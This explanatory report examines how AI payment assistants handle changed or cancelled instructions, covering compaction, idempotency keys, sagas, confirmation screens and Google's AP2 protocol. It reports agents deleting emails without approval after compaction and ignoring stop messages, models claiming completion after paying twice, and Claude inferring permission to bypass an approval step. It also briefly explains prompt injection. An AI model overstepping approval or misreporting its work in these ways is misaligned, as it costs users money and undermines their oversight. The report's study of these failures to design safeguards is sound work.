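Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run successfully on a test inbox for weeks. Yue called trusting it with the real one a "rookie mistake". She explained that the real inbox's size triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

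A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software that runs for a long time has to shorten the history. OpenClaw summarises older messages and keeps recent ones in full, according to the *Compaction* page of its documentation. The original messages stay on disk, but the model no longer sees the older ones. An instruction given at the start is among the first things the software summarises, and if the summary leaves it out, the model continues as if the user had never given it. Current versions check summaries for pending requests, but *Compaction* warns that these can still be lost if the summary runs out of room.

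In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with the model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of them, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so it helped but did not guarantee that the agent would comply.

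Newer models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested several frontier models on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and after ten summaries about two were missing. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

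Salle and colleagues note that an agent can recover its progress from saved files, whereas a rule given in conversation may exist only there. The same problem arises with payments. If the assistant forgets the payee, amount or date of a rent payment, it can look them up in the bank's order. But the order doesn't include "check with me before you pay Sam", and it won't reflect "make it next Monday" until the assistant changes the date. The assistant should therefore apply changes immediately where it can and store any remaining rules outside the conversation. Wang and colleagues stored instructions this way, extracting them from the conversation and adding them back after each summary. This preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested.

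Compaction may not fully explain Yue's case. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said she might have missed something. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored four new messages. It may not have read them until it finished the commands it was already running, but this isn't clear from the published accounts. A user needs a way to stop a payment that does not depend on the model reading a message. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose a similar mechanism, in which the servers that run agents would withdraw an old task's permission to produce output as soon as the instructions change.

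### When a suspected change should pause the payment

Mistaking a remark for a cancellation is usually easier to correct than missing a real cancellation, as long as the assistant tells the user what it has done.

Even so, asking is normally the best first step. A suspected change arrives in a message from the user, so the user is probably still there to answer, and under the earlier rule £900 is enough to justify one question. It is harder to decide what to do if the user doesn't reply before the payment is due.

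Let p be the chance that the user wanted to withdraw the payment. Let L be the expected loss from sending a payment the user no longer wanted, and C the cost of holding back one that the user still wanted. Sending it costs p × L on average, and holding it costs (1 − p) × C. The assistant should therefore hold the payment when:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose late rent costs the user £30 and Sam would not return the £900. The threshold is then 30/930, or about 3%. If there is an even chance that Sam would return the money, L falls to £450 and the threshold rises to about 6%. The chance that "Actually, leave it" withdraws the instruction is far above either figure, so the assistant should hold the payment if it still can. The chance that "I might move out in March" withdraws it is probably below both, since people normally pay rent until they leave. The assistant could mention Monday's payment in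 its reply, but should send it as planned unless the user objects.

These probabilities are rough guesses, and a model may estimate them poorly. A bank could instead sort messages into a few groups. A clear "stop" from an account holder would pause the payment at once, an ambiguous message about that payment would pause it if the user did not answer in time, and a general remark would not affect it.

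The balance is different when a delay is expensive. If the £900 is for the holiday flat and the owner could let it to someone else, holding the payment might cost the user as much as sending it by mistake. The threshold is then about 50%, and the assistant should not hold the payment because of a vague remark. For an insurance premium, L could be even lower and C even higher, because a wrongly paid premium may be refundable, while a missed one could leave the user without cover.

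With Sunday's message about the rent, the assistant may not have this choice, because the bank's cut-off has normally passed by then.

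## Delaying, changing and cancelling a payment already ordered

Even if the assistant correctly understands Wednesday's "make it next Monday", the bank will still send Sam £900 on Friday unless the assistant changes the existing order in time.

### What can happen to a pending payment

Five moves cover most of what a user might want. The assistant can hold a payment, which stops it from going but keeps its details. It can reschedule it, amend the amount, payee or reference, cancel it, or release it. The options shrink as the payment gets closer to leaving:

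| State | Hold | Reschedule or amend | Cancel | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, before the cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | On the due date |
| On hold | Already held | Yes | Yes | After a new check |
| Scheduled, after the cut-off | Only if bank staff can | Only if bank staff can | Only if bank staff can | On the due date |
| Cancellation requested | No | No | Wait for the bank's answer | The bank may still send it |
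| Submitted or settled | No | No | No, only ask for the money back | Already done |
| Cancelled | No | No, order a new payment | Already done | Never |

A cancelled order should stay cancelled. If the user changes their mind again, the assistant should create a new order so that a delayed message about the old order cannot affect the new one.

Each move needs its own check, record and message:

| Move | Check first | Record | Message to the user |
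|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Will waiting make the payment late? | Who asked, and when the hold ends | "Sam's £900 is on hold until 3pm on Monday." |
| Reschedule | Can the bank still move it, and will the money be there on the new date? | Old and new dates | "Sam's £900 will leave next Monday instead of this Friday." |
| Amend | Has the user approved the new details? | Old and new details | "Monday's payment to Sam is now £950." |
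| Cancel | Which payment is it, and has the cut-off passed? | Time of the request, the bank's answer and the final state | "The bank has cancelled Monday's £900 to Sam." |
| Release | Does the user still want exactly this payment? | Result of the check and the bank's reference | "The bank has sent Sam £900." |

The assistant should send these messages only after the bank has confirmed the change. If the bank cannot hold a payment, the assistant has to cancel the order and create it again later.

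### Why "cancel" has to reach the bank

The conversation, the assistant's own task and the bank's order are separate records, and changing one leaves the others as they were. If the bank still allows cancellation when the user writes "leave it", the assistant should take these steps:

1. Ask whether the user means "do not pay".
2. Stop its own work on the payment, including any retry that could order it again.
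3. Find the order in the bank's records and note its reference number.
4. Send the bank a request to cancel that order.
5. Wait for the bank to check the cut-off and mark the order as cancelled.
6. Read the order back, and tell the user it is cancelled only if the bank's record agrees.

An assistant that stops after the second step might tell the user, "OK, I won't pay Sam," but the bank would still send the money on Monday. A language model can write that reply without calling any tool.

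With current products, a user could easily think that deleting an order cancels it. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, people can delete an order they made with Gemini from a list called "My orders", but this "doesn't cancel, refund or stop shipping". To cancel the purchase, they have to contact the merchant.

Google also offers Gemini Spark, an agent for longer and scheduled tasks, though not yet in the UK. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that clicking Stop in the browser panel ends the web browsing but may not end the task. Gemini may continue in a remote browser or with another tool, and the user has to click a different Stop button to cancel the whole task. If a schedule runs while the user is offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action. Turning Spark off pauses its schedules, but turning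 it back on resumes them automatically. Someone who turned it off to prevent a purchase could therefore restart the same task weeks later, although Google designed Spark to ask before buying anything.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation pauses the task that belongs to it, while deleting the task leaves the conversation in place, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs remotely and continues until it needs the user, so closing the computer doesn't stop it. In an undated forum thread, *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, one user complained that repeated requests in the chat had failed to stop a daily share-price update. Another had a task that kept sending notifications but was missing from the page for managing tasks. OpenAI may have fixed these faults since, but the same faults in a payment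 task could be expensive.

### How much the user wants to cancel

Even a clear "cancel" can cover more or less than the user intends:

| Request | Narrow meaning | Wide meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel Sam's rent" | Monday's £900 | The standing order for every month |
| "Cancel the gym" | The next payment | The membership |
| "Stop the rent task" | The assistant's reminder | The bank's order |

Stopping a payment doesn't end the contract behind it. If the assistant blocks a user's next gym payment, the user may still owe the money and will probably have to give the gym notice to end the membership. Even after ending the membership, the user may still have to pay a charge the gym had already submitted.

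For a series of payments, the assistant should normally stop the next one and ask about the rest. The user can cancel the others later, but if the assistant cancels them all by mistake, a landlord might not get next month's rent. If the bank can't skip a single payment, the assistant has to cancel the standing order and set up another that starts a month later.

The rule doesn't work for "stop the rent task", because under the narrow meaning the payment would still go out. The assistant should say that the bank also has an order to pay £900 and ask whether to cancel that too.

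### When a cancellation and a payment cross

Suppose the assistant checks an order one second before noon and finds it waiting. The bank starts sending the money at noon, and the assistant's cancellation request arrives a second later. The check was correct at the time, but it didn't guarantee that the request would arrive before the bank started sending the money.

When a cancellation reaches the bank just as a payment is about to be sent, only the bank can determine which goes through. Its software has to change the order from "scheduled" to either "cancelled" or "sending" in one indivisible step, so that the first request to arrive succeeds and the bank refuses the other. The assistant should therefore rely on the bank's answer to the cancellation request itself.

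Some tools initially return "requested", which means that another system or a member of staff still has to act. The assistant could then write, "I've asked the bank to stop Monday's £900, but it hasn't confirmed yet." It should keep checking the payment's status, and suggest phoning the bank while a call could still stop it. It shouldn't pay Sam from another account in the meantime, because the original payment may still go through.

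If the tool returns nothing after a cancellation request, the assistant can usually repeat the request safely when the request names a particular order, because cancelling the same order twice has no further effect. Repeating a request to "cancel the next payment to Sam Rivera" could cancel two different payments, such as the rent and then the £45 for concert tickets.

### Retries that pay twice

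Repeating a payment is more dangerous than repeating a cancellation. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that includes billing, email and support tickets. The models carried out tasks such as charging customers for an invoice while the software introduced faults. Li used a hidden record of every completed action to detect when a model had done something twice, even if it later refunded the extra charge.

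The six strongest models did very well with one common fault and badly with two others:

| What happened | What the model saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The request was delayed and took effect later | A timeout | 56% |
| The service received the request twice | Success | 74% |

After a timeout, the models usually checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. This works when the request succeeded and only the reply was lost. But if the request is delayed, the model finds nothing and sends a second one, and then both take effect. If the service receives the same request twice, there is no sign of a problem, so nothing prompts the model to check.

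Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a payment request times out at t₀. In one situation the request is lost for good. In the other, the payment goes through after a delay δ, and the list of payments takes a further time λ to show it. If an assistant always completes the payment within time T in the first situation, it must send a second request by t₀ + T. But if

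δ > T + λ

then every check the assistant makes before that second request gives the same result in both situations. So it also sends the second request when the first is merely late, and Sam gets £900 twice.

If the service guarantees that no request can take effect more than Δ after it was sent, the assistant can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and check once. When every delay in LIMBO was 90 seconds, software that assumed a two-minute limit got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a one-hour limit got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

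An idempotency key is a better solution. The assistant attaches this unique label to a payment request and to every retry of it. The bank makes the payment for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Even if the first request arrives after the retry, Sam gets £900 only once because both requests have the same key.

In tests with four models, offering keys for every action that could be duplicated cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Nearly all the models used the keys without being told to. Among retries of delayed requests, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate, while 68% of the 56 whose first attempt had no key caused one. In two more retries, the model made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. The software around the model should therefore create the key, save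 it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

The 56% and 74% figures are probably too high for payments, because LIMBO's billing service, unlike most of its other services, accepted keys from the start. With tools that accepted keys, the strongest models caused duplicates in only 1.5% of runs where the action had taken effect despite an error or timeout. However, an assistant that pays by operating a bank's website probably can't add a key to the request.

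Other results suggest that models could do worse in ordinary use than in the tests. Every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once, which few users would think to give. Without that instruction, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58% to 71% among six models. When software retried failed requests without informing the model, the share of runs with no missing or repeated action fell from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the model reported that it had completed the task, so a user who wants to know whether Sam was paid twice should check the bank's records.

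Each intended payment has its own key, so next month's rent needs a new one. A changed amount also needs a new key, because LIMBO's billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects an old key sent with new details. The key has to be stored outside the conversation, because an assistant that forgets it has paid could otherwise order the rent again under a new key, and the bank would treat that as a separate payment.

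### Changing a payment by replacing it

Idempotency keys don't help when the assistant changes a payment by cancelling one order and creating another. The two orders are meant to be different, so they have different keys. If one step fails, the user can end up with two payments or none:

- If the assistant creates Monday's order first and then fails to cancel Friday's, Sam gets £1,800.
- If it cancels Friday's order first and then fails to create Monday's, Sam gets nothing.

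When an assistant replaces a rent payment, cancelling the old order first is usually safer, since a missing payment is easier to fix than an extra one. The assistant should confirm the cancellation before creating the new order. For an insurance premium, creating the new order first could be better, because a missed payment may do more harm than a duplicate.

Before starting, the assistant should save both steps and the old order's reference so that it can finish after a crash. Afterwards, it should list all pending payments to this Sam Rivera and check that exactly one is for the rent, for £900 on Monday. Looking only for the new order would miss an old one that is still active. If the bank offers a single request to change the date, the assistant should use that, since the bank can keep the old order in place until the change succeeds.

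### Undoing part of a longer task

A change of mind can affect several actions. Suppose an assistant has compared hotels, drafted an itinerary, booked a hotel in Lisbon and reserved a restaurant nearby. Then the user asks for a different hotel. Starting again would waste the research, but booking the new hotel without cancelling the first would leave the user with two bookings.

Zhai and colleagues propose letting users send such revisions while an agent works. Their theory separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always remove text from the agent's working memory, but it can't always undo a booking. They sort actions into those that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. The reversibility ratio of a task T is then:

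ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) / all available tools

Suppose a payment assistant can read the balance, list payments, schedule a payment, cancel a scheduled one and send money immediately. The first four actions count in the numerator, so the ratio ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. The theory predicts that tasks with a lower ρ are harder to revise.

The ratio is a rough guide for payments. It counts tools but not how often the assistant uses them, so it is 0.8 whether the assistant schedules the rent or sends it immediately. It is also fixed before the task begins, but a scheduled payment becomes harder to undo after the cut-off.

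When a revision arrives, the proposed software, called the Revision Absorber, works as follows:

1. It goes through the completed actions in order, skipping those that changed nothing or are fully reversible.
2. It asks a language model whether each remaining action fits the revised request, and stops at the first that does not.
3. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, as far as possible.
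4. It removes the later steps from the agent's working memory and plans the rest again.

In the holiday example, the rule would keep the research and the itinerary draft but cancel the Lisbon hotel. Zhai and colleagues prove that rolling back to this point requires the least compensation and wasted work, assuming that going further back always increases both. But the rule also undoes later actions unrelated to the change, so the user would lose the restaurant table even if the new hotel was next door.

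They tested the method on simulated event planning, travel and publishing tasks. An AI judge scored how well the results fitted the revised request, from 1 to 5. These are the averages for DeepSeek-V3, an older model:

| Response to the revision | Score | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything possible and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
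| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add it to the request and undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as restarting and threw away far less work. But it helped little with cancellations, scoring 2.94 compared with 2.80 for undoing nothing and 3.46 for restarting. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it scored 2.07 overall, no better than ignoring the revision (2.08). Replanning after undoing a step may be too hard for weaker models.

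The idea of compensating for completed steps comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to manage a long job as a series of small steps. Each step T has a compensating step C. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of AI agents. If every step succeeds but the whole job then has to be reversed, the full sequence is:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

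If a step fails, the assistant undoes the completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if it books a hotel and then a train but can't get a flight, it cancels the train first and then the hotel.

SagaLLM also records which actions depend on which, and under what conditions. This could fix the restaurant problem, because the assistant would cancel the table only if the booking depended on the old hotel. For each step, SagaLLM keeps the inputs, the result, the reasons for the decision and what the compensation requires. For a payment, that would include the merchant's refund terms and deadline.

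A completed saga can still cost the user money, for example if a hotel refunds only £180 of a £200 booking. A merchant may also refuse a refund partway through the saga. The assistant should therefore leave non-refundable payments until the other bookings are secure, unless the user could lose the non-refundable items by waiting.

Researchers disagree about whether an assistant needs new permission to compensate for an earlier action, meaning to undo or offset it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as permission to reverse it if the conditions that allowed the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for any compensation. It seems sensible to decide by cost. If cancelling an unwanted hotel is free, the assistant can do it and tell the user, but it should ask before giving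 up £20 or making another payment. The question arises for few systems, since the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

### A short hold before the money leaves

Stopping a payment before it leaves is much easier than compensating for one that has already gone. In May 2025 the UK app-based bank Monzo introduced a button that lets customers undo a bank transfer for a few seconds after approving it. The default is 15 seconds, but customers can choose 10, 30 or 60 instead, according to Monzo's *You can now undo payments*. Product manager Catherine explains there that the bank sends the money only after the timer runs out.

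By early 2026, Monzo customers had undone 1.6 million payments worth £323 million, or about £202 each, according to FStech's *Monzo's Undo Payments tool has prevented £323m of accidental payments* (2026). Customers would have lost less than this without the tool, because some recipients would have returned the money and some customers probably sent a corrected payment straight afterwards. Still, the number of undone payments shows that many people notice something wrong just after approving a payment.

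Customers typically pressed the undo button within nine seconds, but this figure leaves out anyone who noticed a mistake after the 15-second limit, so the limit may be too short. Catherine admits that the bank more or less guessed at 15 seconds after staff found ten too short. In a Monzo survey reported by Finextra's *Monzo launches tool that allows customers to undo payments*, 78% of people who had sent a wrong payment said they realised within a minute. A one-minute hold would catch many more mistakes than a 15-second one, but about a fifth would still get through.

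In the earlier cost example, 1% of £900 payments were unwanted, and users noticed 60% of those when asked. If a one-minute hold stops 78% of the rest, it prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.78 × £900, or about £2.80 per payment. For most bank transfers, that saving justifies a one-minute delay.

The survey figure is probably too high for an assistant, though, because Monzo's customers had just made the payment themselves and were looking at the screen. If an assistant pays while the user is asleep, a one-minute hold will give the user almost no chance to stop the payment. A hold of several hours, with a notification at the start, would suit a payment that only has to arrive by the end of the day.

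Delaying a payment also has drawbacks. The recipient waits longer, and a user who thinks the payment has failed may send it again. Monzo lets customers switch the hold off because not everyone wants their transfers delayed. A hold is impractical when a taxi driver is waiting to be paid or a ticket price expires in 30 seconds, and the user could lose the holiday flat if someone else pays first. For those payments, the user has to catch the mistake before approving.

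### Checking again before release

The longer a payment waits, the more likely something has changed since the user approved it. An assistant can check for some changes without asking the user. For example, Google's agentic checkout, which buys a product for the user, completes the purchase only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed.

An assistant could apply similar rules to a bank transfer:

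- If the amount has risen or the payee's account details have changed, ask for approval again.
- If the user has sent a message that might withdraw the payment, settle what it means first.
- If someone has changed the order in the banking app, ask before restoring the old details.
- If the payment would overdraw the account, warn the user.
- If the user approved the payment months ago, send a reminder.

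When a user approves a payment on Monday for Friday, the delay alone gives the assistant little reason to ask again. There is more reason to ask before an annual subscription renews, because the user may have stopped using the service months earlier.

The assistant has to make these checks while it can still act on the answer. If the bank holds the order, it will send the money without consulting the assistant, so the assistant should check before the cut-off. If the assistant orders the payment on the day, it can check just beforehand, but the rent could then be late if the user doesn't answer a question in time. OpenAI's scheduled tasks, for example, pause when an action needs approval and stay paused until the user reviews it.

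### When "leave it" arrives

Suppose the assistant moved the rent to next Monday as the user asked. Under the 6.20pm rule used earlier, the user can cancel it until Friday evening. If "actually, leave it" means "do not pay", the result depends on when the message arrives:

| Message arrives | Bank's order | What the assistant does | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 3pm | Scheduled, before the cut-off | Asks what the user means, cancels the order and reads it back | "The bank has cancelled Monday's £900 to Sam." |
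| Sunday, 8pm | Scheduled, after the cut-off | Asks what the user means and finds out whether bank staff can stop it | "I can't cancel the £900 now. It will leave tomorrow unless the bank's staff can stop it." |
| Monday, as the bank sends the money | Submitted | Tries to cancel if the bank accepts requests, then checks the final state | "I've asked the bank to stop the £900, but it may be too late." |
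| Monday, after Sam receives it | Settled | Offers to help ask for the money back | "Sam already has the £900. Shall I draft a message asking for it back?" |

If the message arrives at 6.15pm on Friday, the assistant may not have time to ask. It can cancel the order immediately, explain what it has done, and create a new order if the user wanted to keep the payment.

The assistant could avoid the early cut-off by storing the instruction and ordering an instant payment only at noon on Monday. It could then act on Sunday's message without involving the bank, which would have no order to cancel. But the rent would depend on the assistant working at noon, and the bank might ask the user to authenticate the payment then. An order held by the bank would go out even if the assistant was offline. For a user who rarely changes the rent, scheduling the payment with the bank is probably better, with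 a reminder on Friday afternoon while there is still time to cancel.

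## What a confirmation should show, and how it is tied to the payment

After the user writes "make it next Monday", the assistant should get approval for the new date before it changes the bank's order. The user can catch a mistake at this point only if the confirmation shows it. Suppose that Wednesday is 9 December and the bank has the 6.20pm cut-off used earlier. The user needs seven details to judge the payment:

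| Detail | For the rent | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Sam Rivera, your landlord, account ending 7730 | This is the wrong Sam Rivera. |
| Amount and fees | £900, no fee | The rent has gone up to £950. |
| Date | Monday 14 December | "Next Monday" meant the 21st. |
| Source account | Current account ending 4821 | The rent money is in another account. |
| Changes since the last approval | The date, which was Friday 11 December | The assistant has changed something else too. |
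| Last moment to cancel | 6.20pm on Friday 11 December | Deciding over the weekend will be too late. |
| What cannot be undone | The bank can't take the money back after sending it | The account number is worth a second look. |

A poor confirmation might look like this:

> Update payment to Sam Rivera?
>
> Buttons: Confirm / Cancel

It leaves out nearly everything in the table, and "Cancel" could mean rejecting the new date or stopping the rent altogether. A better version would be:

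> Move your rent payment to Monday 14 December?
>
> £900 to Sam Rivera, your landlord (account ending 7730), from your current account (ending 4821). No fee.
>
> Only the date changes. Sam will get one payment, and nothing will leave on Friday 11 December.
>
> You can cancel until 6.20pm on Friday. Once the bank sends the money, it can't take it back.
>
> If you don't answer by 6.20pm on Thursday, the £900 will leave on Friday as planned.
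>
> Buttons: Move to Monday / Keep Friday / Don't pay Sam

The Friday deadline might have prevented the problem with Sunday's message, because the user would have known to decide before the weekend. The extra reading seems worthwhile for a £900 payment, but a confirmation for a £4 coffee doesn't need this much text.

### Evidence that prompts show too little

Many agents ask for approval without giving people enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had flaws that would allow them to. Inadequate or missing user review contributed to 105 of these. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, and in 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid constant prompts. Some reports involved both.

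The uninformative prompts showed the command the agent would run, but not its effect. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a long chain of shell commands. Short prompts can be just as unhelpful. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file. A payment assistant would have the same problem if it asked the user to approve "execute transfer 48213".

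These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people mostly report failures. The remedy that Zhong and colleagues propose would also work for payments. Their software holds back an agent's changes to files and lists them for the user before making them permanent. A bank could prepare the payment order first and build the confirmation from it, instead of relying on the assistant's description.

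Approval prompts are much more common in products than in research. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They found that 15 of the products ask users to approve individual actions, but only five papers cover such approvals, compared with 13 on writing rules in advance. Designers therefore have little evidence about what a prompt should contain.

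Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested actions that look harmless until someone considers the earlier steps. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from raw invoice data, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt looks wrong. Similarly, a request to create a £900 payment to Sam on Monday looks correct, but if Friday's order is still in place, Sam will get £1,800.

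Eighty volunteers each used one of four designs to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each design had 20 participants:

| What the confirmation showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
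| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design follows four principles:

- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact action, as recorded by trusted software and not as described by the agent.
- State the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones.
- Link each claim to its evidence, and show where evidence is missing.

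Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising it may also have helped, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the last design had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

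The extra refusals of legitimate requests could matter in practice, because unwanted payments are rare. If the study's rates held for 1,000 payments, ten of them unwanted, the last design would stop about three more unwanted payments than the short description, but users would also refuse about 58 more payments they wanted. The real number of extra refusals would probably be much lower, because people know their own rent better than a stranger's invoices, and the many unsafe requests in the study may have made participants suspicious.

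The study assumed that the statement of consequences was correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A summary that misses a violation without indicating any doubt could make people less careful than a plain log would. For payments, the bank can avoid much of this risk by listing all pending payments to Sam from its own records.

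### Making the bank send what the user approved

A confirmation is useful only if the bank then sends the payment the user confirmed. A language model could change a digit when it copies an account number from one step to the next. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a payment assistant from Mastercard and Singapore Management University that avoids this by storing the user's payment details in fixed fields, where ordinary software reads them when needed. If a card number is missing, the assistant pauses, asks the user for it and checks it with a standard checksum.

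In a test of 1,000 requests with simulated payments, the system succeeded on at least 99.6% of each type of task with GPT-4.1, but on only 39.6% of payment requests with Qwen3 32B. Fixed fields protect the details, but they preserve a wrong account number as reliably as a right one, and the model still has to choose the right procedure.

Ryt AI, the Malaysian bank's assistant, can take payment details from a photographed bill or a screenshot of a chat, according to Chua and colleagues. The software might misread an amount, or the screenshot might come from a scammer, so the confirmation should state where the details came from. If the user chooses Edit on Ryt's summary, the bank should treat the edited payment as a new one that needs its own approval.

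The bank or wallet should also create the confirmation screen itself, using the same fields it will use for the payment. If the assistant writes the text, it could name the landlord while filling in the friend's account number.

The assistant should not control whether the screen appears either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude sometimes used a tool set to "Needs approval" without asking. In one case it created an email draft and then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft email does little harm, but a bank should refuse any payment without an approval on record, even if the assistant has inferred permission.

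EU law already ties approval to the payment through a rule called dynamic linking, in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. When a payer has to authenticate a remote electronic payment, they must see the amount and payee, and authentication must produce a code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The UK kept an equivalent rule after leaving the EU.

A bank could implement the rule like this:

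code = f(key, payee, amount)

The key is a secret that the assistant can't read, and f is a function whose output nobody can, in practice, predict without the key. Before sending the money, the bank recalculates the code from the order it is about to carry out. If the assistant has changed £900 to £950, or the landlord's account to the friend's, the codes differ and the bank refuses the payment.

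The rule does not mention the date. Moving the rent from Friday to Monday changes neither the payee nor the amount, so the same code would be valid for both days. For payments ordered by an assistant, the bank could include more:

code = f(key, payee, amount, date, source account, order number, expiry time)

The order number stops the assistant from using one approval for two payments, and the expiry time stops it from using an old approval after circumstances have changed. For Wednesday's date change, the approval should expire at 6.20pm on Thursday, because the bank can't move Friday's payment after that. Otherwise, a user who taps "Move to Monday" on Friday morning might cause a second payment.

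CHEQ, a proposed protocol, would apply similar ideas to AI agents in general. Jonathan Rosenberg and colleagues submitted it in 2025 as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A person would confirm an agent's proposed action through a signed object before the action takes effect. They could also supply private details, such as a card number, without revealing them to the agent. CHEQ began as an individual draft, which has no formal standing as a standard and expires after six months unless someone renews it.

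### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced a more detailed system for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in text hijack the agent reading it, and therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the approval screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model.

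AP2 uses two signed mandates for each purchase. A mandate is "closed" when it covers one exact purchase and "open" when it only sets limits:

| Mandate | Closed | Open | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant's signed list of items and prices | Permitted merchants, items and quantities | The merchant |
| Payment | Payee, amount, payment method, a link to the checkout and, optionally, a payment date | Limits on payees, payment methods, amounts, dates, total spending and frequency | The firms that supply the card details and process the payment |

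If the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent prepares both closed mandates and passes them to the approval screen.
3. The screen shows them to the user, authenticates the user and signs them with the user's key. In some versions, the company behind the agent signs with its own key, which the agent can't access.
4. The merchant and the payment firms check the signatures and the link between the mandates before taking the money.

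The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, requires the checkout mandate to contain the full checkout and the merchant's signature. The mandate is signed after the merchant signs, so its signature also covers the merchant's. If the merchant changed the price after the user approved it, the mandate would no longer match the checkout.

A user who will be absent approves open mandates in advance, for example to buy a pair of shoes if the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment firms receive both sets and check that the purchase stays within the user's limits. If their software doesn't recognise a limit, they treat it as broken. A merchant that can't tell whether the purchase qualifies can ask the user to return and approve it directly.

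To prevent double purchases, the agent must not use an open mandate again until it has a signed rejection of the first attempt. A separate recurrence limit can allow repeated payments, such as one a month for up to 12 months.

This could suit rent, but AP2 is mainly for shopping. Each payment mandate refers to a checkout signed by a merchant. Sam probably has no software for signing one, though a letting agency might. AP2 also doesn't support real-time bank transfers yet, though they are on its roadmap.

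A signature protects a value from changes but doesn't ensure that everyone reads it the same way. AP2 defines amount limits in cents, so 20000 means $200, but one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50. Software that read this as dollars would allow 100 times as much as software that read it as cents. In another example, for a $150 pet rabbit, the agent sends the text for the approval screen separately from the mandate that the user signs. The two amounts match, but the software that displays the screen should check this itself, because a faulty agent could otherwise show one price and obtain a signature for another.

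Mandates can carry an expiry time, and AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task requires. The open mandates in its examples last an hour. This limits the damage a faulty agent can do, but would be too short for a user waiting weeks for concert tickets to go on sale.

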